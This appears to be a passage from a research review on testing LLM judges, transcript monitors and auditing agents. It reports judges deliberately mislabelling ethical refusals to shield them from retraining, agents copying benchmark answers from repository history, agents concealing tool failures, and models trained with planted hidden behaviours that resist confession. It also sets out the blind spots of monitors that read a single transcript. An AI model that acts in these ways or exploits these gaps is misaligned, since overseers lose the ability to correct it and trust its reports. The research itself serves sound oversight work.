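A judge that picks the first answer about 50% of the time overall can still be affected by answer order, because it might favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. For the median judge, this happened on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this kind of correction raised consistency from about 60% to 85%. Running both orders doubles the number of judgments, and when the two verdicts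 conflict, the designer still doesn't know which answer is better.

Length bias seems to have become less of a problem. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, and Norman and colleagues contrast this with much larger effects in research from around 2023. But they used only one rubric, and the older studies measured the effect differently. The result is also slightly surprising, because longer answers are sometimes more complete and therefore better, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. A cleaner test would be to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the verdict changes. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a judge, has adjusted its scores for length since 2024.

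Judges may also prefer their own output, and using a different model as the judge may not be enough to fix this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its answers resembled the judge's.

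All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the study still found a correlation between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges were all 2024 models, so the size of the effect may differ today.

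Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to favour people like themselves, but it needn't involve favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. If it has learned the same error as the model it is grading, it will mark that error as correct, even when the author's identity is hidden.

### When the judge is told what its verdict is for

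*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a judge how its label will be used can bias the label. The test used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help run a surveillance system. Judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

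In the standard version, the prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models out of this behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said developers would train against transcripts labelled compliant, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label to protect it.

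Leaving out the sentence about consequences helped, but Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of cases. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, and the rubric was loose enough for a judge to count a refusal as obedience to some higher instruction. Lynch and colleagues then wrote a stricter rubric that classed any refusal, even an ethical one, as non-compliant. With the original consequence restored, Mythos Preview's error rate was 6.7%, but it returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

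Ambiguity in the rubric therefore made much of the mislabelling possible, but it doesn't explain why the errors depended so heavily on the consequence. That dependence looks like a failure of disposition. The researchers also tried adding a "decline to label" option to the looser rubric. Claude judges mostly chose it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. The option is still useful because a pipeline can send declined cases to a person, whereas nothing flags a confident wrong label for review.

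Judges from other developers mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4% of the standard cases. The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that the other judges are more trustworthy in general. They might give biased labels on other subjects. Xie and colleagues cite the experiment and add that such a bias could compound in a team of agents, where biased labels feed into the lead agent's conclusions.

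### Measuring shared errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models. A misconception that is common in this material could end up in all of these models. If a judge shares misconceptions with the model it grades, it will tend to miss the errors they cause.

Counting how often two models are both right or both wrong is a poor measure of this. Two models that are each 90% accurate will match 82% of the time even if their errors are unrelated (81% both right, 1% both wrong). An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this chance agreement but treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that counts only identical answers as agreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

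For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c<sub>obs</sub>*. For questions with *n* options, the agreement expected from unrelated models is:

$$c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

Here *p̄<sub>1</sub>* and *p̄<sub>2</sub>* are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both land on the same wrong option. CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

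$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

For example, suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 72 and give the same wrong answer on eight, so they agree on 80 and *c<sub>obs</sub>* is 0.80. Two equally accurate but unrelated models would agree on about 65, including one or two where both give the same wrong answer. CAPA is therefore (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A CAPA of zero would mean the models agree no more than unrelated ones.

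Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not establish the cause, and they used multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to long pieces of work. If it does, choosing the most capable judge available could mean choosing one that shares more blind spots with the capable models it grades.

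### What a panel adds

Designers often try to reduce errors by having several judges vote. How well this works depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of cases. If instead all three are wrong on the same 10% of cases and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 13%. Adding more judges that are wrong on those same cases cannot bring the error rate below 10%.

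The shared blind spot also makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. Such a verdict would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with about 1.5% if the judges' errors were independent. The judges may agree because they share a misconception, as two leading models apparently did when they approved Xu's flawed test scenarios.

Judges can perform worse when they see each other's views. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and Qu in which a shared misleading cue from peers led a majority-vote safety panel to flag every harmless item it saw. Designers can avoid this by collecting the votes separately. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that using judges to check other judges was largely ineffective.

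Panels are more useful when the task is to find problems, because one member can catch what the others missed. The designer can keep every finding instead of taking a vote, though this produces more false alarms.

### Judges that audit benchmarks

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models in this way to look for faults in benchmarks for agents. Each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a scoring method and a computing environment, and faults often come from mismatches between these parts. In one task, the instruction named one data file but the reference solution used another, so an agent that followed the instruction would have got the wrong answer.

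Their best test uses 50 bioinformatics tasks that outside experts had independently reviewed. The experts revised 17 of them, and the researchers split these revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models audited the same tasks:

| Auditing model | Issues identified exactly | Including partial matches | Findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 19 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 |
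| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 |
| All five combined | 20 | 23 | 383 |

The best single model identified just over half of the issues, and the five together identified 83%. The models evidently have different strengths, but their misses overlap. If the misses had been independent, the five models together would have missed about one issue instead of four. Some issues may be harder for all the models. Gemini 3.0 Flash came close to nearly every issue but identified fewer than half exactly, so noticing that something is wrong in an area is easier than working out what it is.

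Five audits cost less than $15 in total. They also produced 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues reviewed these and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults. Removing duplicates left five distinct problems. The other findings included low-priority clarifications and warnings about scoring. Sorting the findings took a person under an hour, which is reasonable for a benchmark that other researchers will rely on.

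The experts also missed faults. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the expert review did not, so a score based only on the experts' revisions would count the models' flags as false alarms. The study also covers a second benchmark, where the original authors confirmed 12 faults. The auditing process had found those faults, so we can't tell from them how many it missed.

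### Where a judge's misses collect

An average can also hide a weakness within a single competency, such as catching errors. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* warns against using specialised judges outside their field. Lynch and colleagues' results show that even a capable general judge can go wrong on one sensitive subject.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a simple formula for what happens when a system corrects the errors its judge catches. If the supervisee is right a fraction *s* of the time and the judge catches a fraction *c* of its errors, the share of correct results after correction is:

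$$s + (1-s)c$$

If a supervisee is right two-thirds of the time and a judge catches 70% of its errors, 90% of the final results are correct. Anyone who looks only at those results will overestimate the supervisee, an effect Azevedo calls masking. He recommends recording the supervisee's uncorrected performance and basing its authority on that record. His evidence is theory and simulations, but the arithmetic holds for any system of this kind.

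The formula treats *c* as one number, but it can vary by type of error. Suppose a supervisee makes 100 errors, 80 in calculations and 20 in citations. The judge catches 85% of the calculation errors and 10% of the citation errors, or 70% overall. It misses 12 calculation errors and 18 citation errors, so the share of errors that are in citations rises from 20% in the supervisee's work to 60% in what reaches the user.

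Training can widen this gap. If developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward, training pushes the supervisee strongly to fix its calculations but only weakly to fix its citations. Once calculation errors have fallen from 80 to 20, the judge's average catch rate is 47.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Testers should therefore report a catch rate for each kind of error and measure it again after training.

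### Competencies to test

| Competency | How to test it | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: telling good answers from bad | Compare verdicts with known answers on several kinds of task, and report kappa or balanced accuracy | Kinds of error that the test didn't include |
| Consistency: giving the same verdict again | Run the same cases several times | Whether the verdict is right |
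| Impartiality: ignoring what shouldn't matter | Change the order, length, author or stated use of the verdict, and count changed verdicts | Irrelevant features that nobody thought to vary |
| Independence from the supervisee's errors | Compare the catch rate on the supervisee's own errors with the rate on equally difficult errors from unrelated models | Errors that a later version of the supervisee will make |

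Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge before deploying it, at a minimum with a measure that corrects for chance, in both answer orders, over at least three runs and on at least two contrasting benchmarks. They accept a position bias below 0.10, which would still allow a judge to pick the answer in one position 59% of the time. Their protocol doesn't vary what the judge is told its verdict will be used for, and it doesn't measure shared errors.

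Claude Opus 4.6 shows why those omissions matter. It had the highest kappa of the 21 judges on JudgeBench and almost no position bias, but it mislabelled 62.2% of the cases in Lynch and colleagues' standard condition. A company following the recommended protocol would have had good reason to choose this judge and no warning about how it might label refusals for a training set.

Unlike most properties of a judge, independence also depends on the supervisee. The same judge might catch most of one model's errors and few of another's, so a company that switches to a new supervisee has to test the judge again on that model. The test requires a collection of the new model's mistakes, with correct answers from a source other than the judge.

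## What a monitor can tell from one transcript

A judge grades a finished answer, while a monitor reads the transcript of a run and looks for misconduct. Some misconduct leaves no trace in the transcript. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." If the software has mixed up two customers' records, the address is someone else's, but the transcript looks the same as it would if the address were right. To find the leak, someone could change the other customer's address and send the same request again. If the assistant's answer changes too, it depends on data the assistant shouldn't have used.

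Telling whether the system leaked therefore requires comparing two runs, and a monitor usually sees only one. The same is true of telling whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness), or agrees with whatever opinion the user has just expressed. Computer scientists call these 2-safety hyperproperties, meaning that it takes two runs to show a violation.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free but the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine alone, but together they suggest that the confidential reason affected the offer.

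### The best possible score

Xu's study of leaked customer data starts from a limit on the balanced accuracy of any monitor that reads one transcript:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of good runs differ from those of bad runs. Good and bad runs may have different probabilities of producing a transcript in a given set, such as all transcripts that give a blood group as a delivery address. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets.

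The proof is short. Let *A* be the set of transcripts that the monitor passes. The monitor passes a share *P*<sub>good</sub>(*A*) of the good runs and flags a share 1 − *P*<sub>bad</sub>(*A*) of the bad ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_{good}(A) + 1 - P_{bad}(A)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_{good}(A) - P_{bad}(A)\right]$$

The last bracket can't exceed TV, because TV is the largest difference of this kind. A monitor reaches this limit by passing exactly the transcripts that good runs produce more often than bad runs do. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a randomized monitor's score is an average of deterministic monitors' scores.

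- If TV is 0, good and bad runs produce the same transcripts equally often, and no monitor can beat 50%.
- If TV is 0.5, the limit is 75%. Suppose half of all leaks show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group for an address, and the other half look genuine. The best monitor flags the wrong kinds and passes everything else. It catches 50% of the leaks and raises no false alarms.
- If TV is 1, no transcript could come from both a good run and a bad one, and a perfect score is possible.

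The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so the same limit applies to more capable monitors. Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a standard result in statistics and claims only that applying it to AI monitors is new. The inequality is hard to apply to a deployed system because the operator would have to know how often the system's bad runs produce each kind of transcript.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these violations. Yet the 75% monitor above raises no false alarms and catches half of them. Pandey and colleagues' theorem and Xu's limit differ in what counts as a false alarm. The theorem covers every conceivable system, including one that tells every customer that their address is "O+" without looking at anyone's data. Flagging that system would be a false alarm because it leaks nothing.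 Xu's limit covers only the runs that a particular system produces, and in those runs a blood group in the address field may well be a reliable sign of a leak.

### Where monitors lose points

Xu built a test in which TV is known exactly. It has 40 scenarios, each about one personal detail, with four possible values of the same type and format. For each case, a program draws two of the four values and flips a coin to decide which belongs to the customer and which to someone else. A good run states the customer's value and a leak states the other. The coin makes every value equally likely in good runs and leaks, so TV is 0. To raise TV, the program replaces a chosen share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, so replacing 50% of them gives a TV of 0.5.

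The nine monitors ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, a perfect score was possible, but they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts:

- What no monitor could see. This is the gap between 100% and the limit.
- What this monitor didn't know. A clue in the transcript may mean something only to a monitor with particular background knowledge.
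- What it failed to use. This is the gap between the monitor's score and the best score possible with its knowledge.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 and a monitor scores 60%. No monitor could score above 75%, so 25 of the 40 missing points are unattainable. If the best possible score with this monitor's knowledge is 65%, then 10 of the remaining 15 points are lost because it lacks knowledge, and five because it doesn't make full use of the knowledge it has.

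The experiment isolates the last two parts. In one version, every leak showed the wrong kind of value. All the models presumably know what a delivery address looks like, so their 39-point shortfall came from failing to use the evidence. In another version, every leak showed the same value, one of the field's four. A program that knew this value marked a leak would have scored 100%, but general knowledge about addresses doesn't reveal that. The models averaged 49.8%, and their whole shortfall came from not knowing which value to look for.

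Xu tested seven models with and without an instruction to check for the right kind of value. The instruction raised their scores on the obvious leaks by 25 points, which closed 61% of the gap. The remaining 16 points are unexplained. The models may lack some ability or need a further instruction. When TV was 0, their scores with the instruction stayed at about 50%, as the limit requires.

### A second run and a rule for comparing

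To test the effects of information and procedure separately, Xu returned to leaks that look exactly like good answers. Some monitors also saw a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed. Others saw the customer's true value. Half of the monitors received a rule to block the response if the stated value differed and approve it if the value was the same.

| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
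|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Neither the true value nor the rule was much use alone. One model scored 49% when given only the true value. Given both, all six models tested this way made no mistakes, so they could clearly compare two values.

Asking a monitor to imagine the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, whereas picking at random from the field's four values would have matched 25% of the time. In 62% of cases, the models repeated the value they had seen. When they invented a different one, the rule required them to block the response, but they did so only 15% of the time. They were right to distrust evidence they had made up, but they should then have said that they couldn't tell. When Xu offered them that option,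 they chose it in 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean responses. Monitors therefore need a separate test of whether they can recognise when a transcript doesn't contain enough information to decide.

Three further experiments suggest that the limit holds in other settings more reliably than the remedy does. In a test of whether an assistant echoes the user's opinion, monitors with one transcript again scored about 50%. With a second run and a rule, they averaged 83.9%, but scores ranged from 100% down to 50% for GPT-4o-mini, which was nearly perfect on leaks. In a test with longer sessions, five of seven monitors did well, but the other two monitors' scores fell by up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. In the last experiment, which used transcripts from a real fault in software that serves language models, monitors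 scored 92.6% with a second run and a rule, though the paper's appendix gives 91.1%.

### How much of the response to compare

Real systems word the same answer differently each time, so a monitor that flags any difference between two runs will flag almost everything. Xu's monitors did well when they compared only the stated value. If a leaking system shows one of four values at random, two runs will match by chance a quarter of the time. The monitor then catches 75% of leaks, which gives an expected balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The measured score was 88.4%. With four runs, the expected score rises to 99.2%, and the measured score was 99.3%.

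A monitor needs more runs if the leak only shifts the probability of an answer. To detect a shift of size ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε² runs in each condition, or roughly 100 runs for a shift of 10 percentage points and 10,000 for one point. In the scheduling example, the monitor can't rule out from a single pair of runs that the assistant picks its slots at random.

Comparing only one part of the response also leaves the rest unwatched. Xu tested this with responses that mentioned a second personal detail in passing:

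| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in the other detail | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested detail only | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Any difference at all | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A formula describes the trade-off. Let *P* be the probability that a leak falls in one of the parts being compared, and *β* the probability that none of those parts varies harmlessly between runs. The false-alarm rate is 1 − *β*. The monitor misses a leak only if it falls elsewhere and nothing it compares happens to vary, so the detection rate is 1 − (1 − *P*)*β*. Balanced accuracy is therefore:

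$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + P\beta\right)$$

Suppose a response has 10 parts, each equally likely to carry the leak, and each varies harmlessly 20% of the time. Comparing one part catches 28% of leaks, with 20% false alarms. Comparing all 10 catches every leak but raises false alarms on 89% of good responses. Comparing four or five parts gives the best balanced accuracy, which is still only 58%. If the harmless variation falls to 1% per part, comparing all 10 has a balanced accuracy of 95%. Reducing the variation, for instance by comparing meanings and ignoring wording, therefore helps more than choosing the parts carefully.

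Comparing the wrong features can mislead people too. Pandey and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant, and their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they read the raw output, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their program had been counting a word that happened to differ. After correcting this, they found no leak in 80 trials.

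Designers can sometimes remove the need for a comparison. A scheduling assistant that receives only free and busy times can't leak the reasons someone is busy, but it also can't use those reasons where they would have helped.

### Two judges approve a biased test

The flawed scenarios that two leading models approved came from the first version of Xu's test, which used hand-written values. The test made sense only if nobody could tell from one transcript whether a value was the customer's or someone else's.

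Xu then ran a sign test, which counts how often one side of a pair ranks higher than the other. In 28 of the pairs, one value was larger, later or of a higher tier than the other, and in 25 of those 28, that value was the leaked one. If either value were equally likely to be the higher one, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by distrusting large numbers. The bias is visible only when someone compares all the scenarios.

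The repaired test, which used coin flips, overturned three findings. One model that had seemed stuck at 50% whatever help it received reached 79%. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but that result reversed. Monitors that had the true value but no rule had appeared to score 90%, but they scored 68.2% once the size clue was gone. Xu concludes that a claim about what a transcript cannot reveal needs a proof, and that agreement between model judges cannot replace one. This one failure doesn't show how often judges make the mistake, but it is enough to show that their approval alone can't be relied on.

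### What newer models change

The limit will still apply to newer models, but the scores will become outdated. Xu's paper is a single-author preprint, the task is narrow, and none of the nine models is from a later generation than Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title also says that what monitors miss is not a matter of capability, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Xu found no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but a test of nine models could have detected only a very strong one. One sentence in the prompt raised scores by 25 points, so a newer model might make the same check without being told.

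Pandey and colleagues independently checked this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine models judged the scheduling assistant's steps one at a time. Eight flagged nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth flagged something in three, about as often as it flagged harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17. This fits the claim that the missing information was the problem. But the 30 trials were ten scenarios repeated three times, and the researchers don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so a perfect score could also come from a model that flags every pair.

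Newer models do much better when the misconduct is visible in a single transcript. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit recordings of agents doing office tasks. When it checked every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. These figures may overstate its performance, because the researchers kept only runs on which two existing labels agreed and counted a refusal to audit as a flag.

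Detection still depended on what the monitor read and how it was prompted. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used simple rules to select which actions the model would read. With the initial rules and a generic prompt, the system caught 37.0% of the unsafe runs. After the model studied examples of failures and rewrote the rules and prompt, detection rose to 72.8%, at less than half the token cost. False alarms fell to 5.9% on the final test, although they were 24.2% on a separate validation set. Some of the remaining misses occurred because the recordings identified the buttons an agent clicked by number and left out their labels, so the rules couldn't pick out the risky clicks.

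### Checking one transcript fact by fact

A monitor can miss a violation even when a single transcript contains all the evidence, if it doesn't combine that evidence. In 22 of 60 runs of another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent's disclosures from a calendar were each permitted but together revealed more than the user had agreed to. With a guard that checked each action against the agent's purpose, this still happened in 20 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented it in every run and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

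*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole sets of requirements. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, most of them yes-or-no. A program answers those it can from the logs, such as questions about prices and dates, and the model answers the rest, using only the relevant part of the transcript for each. The model also writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for stating what a program must satisfy. The Z3 solver then checks whether the answers meet the requirements.

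In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the solver rejects the bookings.

The example also contains an error that no solver could catch. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formal version requires only that it start no earlier, so a booking from 17 March would pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from language models misreading the request or the transcript.

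They compared FormalJudge with ordinary judges on the work of seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 throughout. The table shows average accuracy.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Keeping to the user's requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
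| Deceivers | Hiding a failure from the user | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The average gain over the ordinary judge is 17.7 points, slightly more than the paper's claimed 16.6%. Language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the reference answers for the first two benchmarks, so FormalJudge's score there partly measures agreement with its own underlying model.

The Deceivers result has firmer ground truth because the researchers broke the agents' tools on purpose. In one case, an agent couldn't open a file but wrote a detailed memo about its contents anyway. The ordinary judge called this honest because the memo was coherent. FormalJudge counts a run as deceptive if a tool failed, the agent gave a substantive answer, and the agent didn't mention the failure, and it found that this run met all three conditions. With this method, even a 7-billion-parameter model was more than 90% accurate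 at judging 72-billion-parameter agents.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the solver. People wrote 15 questions specifically to detect this kind of deception, and a few lines of ordinary code could combine the answers. The main comparison doesn't include a judge with the same questions but no solver, so the gain may come mostly from telling the judge what to check, as in Xu's experiment. FormalJudge also can't find a leak that looks exactly like a good answer, because the facts it would need aren't in the transcript.

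### Comparing many runs

FormalJudge depends on someone knowing what to check. Hodoscope (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is a tool for finding misconduct that nobody has thought of yet. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same benchmark, and shows a person what one group does unusually often.

The tool splits each transcript into single actions, and a language model summarises each one in general terms, such as "searched for a function definition". A second model converts the summaries into numbers that place similar actions close together on a map. The tool then highlights areas where one group has many actions and the others have few. A person reads some of these actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

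Hodoscope exposed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. The model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for how often it looked through the projects' history, which still contained the original code, and it was copying that code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. The scores move in steps of 6.25 points, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. Each of the smaller drops would then amount to two tasks and could partly be chance.

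Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The cheating in the other two tests was already known.

| Test | Share of actions that were cheating | Position of first case with Hodoscope | Position in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

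That is a 6- to 23-fold reduction, but it measures only how fast a reviewer finds one kind of cheating, not how many other kinds the reviewer would miss. If every group cheats equally often, nothing stands out, and a single bad run may be too rare to show up on the map. Unlike Xu's second run, the comparison doesn't hold everything else fixed, so a difference may only mean that one model tends to work in another way.

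A monitor can use what Hodoscope finds. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, and the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem once they described the trick. This is a single case, but the effect resembles that of Xu's added instruction.

Such hints can also make a monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the prompts of four monitors. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, became better at telling cheating from honest work, and GPT-5.4-nano barely changed. But the detection rate of GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, fell from 86% to 58% with false alarms held at 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples led this model to focus on particular tricks and rely less on its broader judgement. Anyone who adds examples to a monitor's prompt should therefore test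 it again, including on kinds of cheating that the examples don't cover.

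## Auditing agents that search models for hidden behaviour

Some violations show up only when someone compares two runs, and a monitor usually has just one. An auditing agent talks to the model directly, so it can create a second run by repeating a question with one detail changed, then compare the answers. But it has to guess what might be wrong with the model, because it isn't given a particular event to judge. It also has to choose questions that would confirm or rule out the guess, and decide when it has found something.

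Researchers test these agents with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and check whether the agent finds it. Earlier work offered only a handful of models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built and released 56.

### One audit, step by step

One of the planted behaviours is "contextual optimism". The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A successful audit goes roughly like this:

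1. The instructions tell the agent that its target, a fictional model called PRISM-4, has one planted behaviour. The agent has to keep a research log and write a file on each candidate behaviour.
2. The agent chats with the target. Nothing looks wrong, because nobody has mentioned Anthropic.
3. The agent calls a tool that makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. A helper model supplies 20 or 100 different openings. In some of the resulting messages, the imaginary user claims to work at Anthropic.
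4. The agent now has a hypothesis. It tests how the target treats users from different AI companies and finds the favouritism.
5. It writes down the trigger, the change in behaviour, quotations as evidence, similar cases that had no effect, and its confidence.
6. It keeps searching until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then cuts its list to at most ten candidates.
7. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

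With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another. It rarely succeeded with chat alone.

Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous. An agent that always listed "flatters users" and "agrees with users who are wrong" would probably get credit for two of the benchmark's 14 behaviours without asking the target anything. A successful list can also contain nine answers that don't match the planted behaviour. Some of these may describe real quirks left over from the original model, but the score doesn't distinguish them from false findings.

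### How AuditBench made its models

The 14 behaviours range from flattery, which appears in most conversations, to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of teaching the model not to confess to it.

Half of the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, in an earlier version of the benchmark, models trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

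To prevent this, the researchers used an automated questioner to extract confessions, then had another model rewrite the answers without the confessions. The milder anti-confession training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stricter kind also penalised the original confessions, and brought the confession rates in the earlier version down to about 2% and 1%. All the models still showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

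### Success rates by tool and target

The agent could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Three of the tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer, user sampling makes the target write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format and lets the target continue a document. Each of these three also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs and the agent receives all the results.

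Other tools use the target's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break this activity into features with readable labels, and activation oracles are models that describe it in words. Steering changes the activity, for example to push the target towards honesty.

| Extra tool | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
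| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different results for different targets. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder anti-confession training, and in 82.6% of runs on those with the stricter kind. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on conversation-trained models.

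The hardest targets were conversation-trained models with the stricter anti-confession training. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training, and this may explain part of the drop.

The tools that use a model's internal activity helped mainly on the easiest targets, document-trained models with the milder training, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In one case, sparse autoencoders pointed the agent towards AI governance, and it found a planted bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. But with scaffolded text completion, which doesn't use the model's internals, the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

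### When good evidence doesn't help

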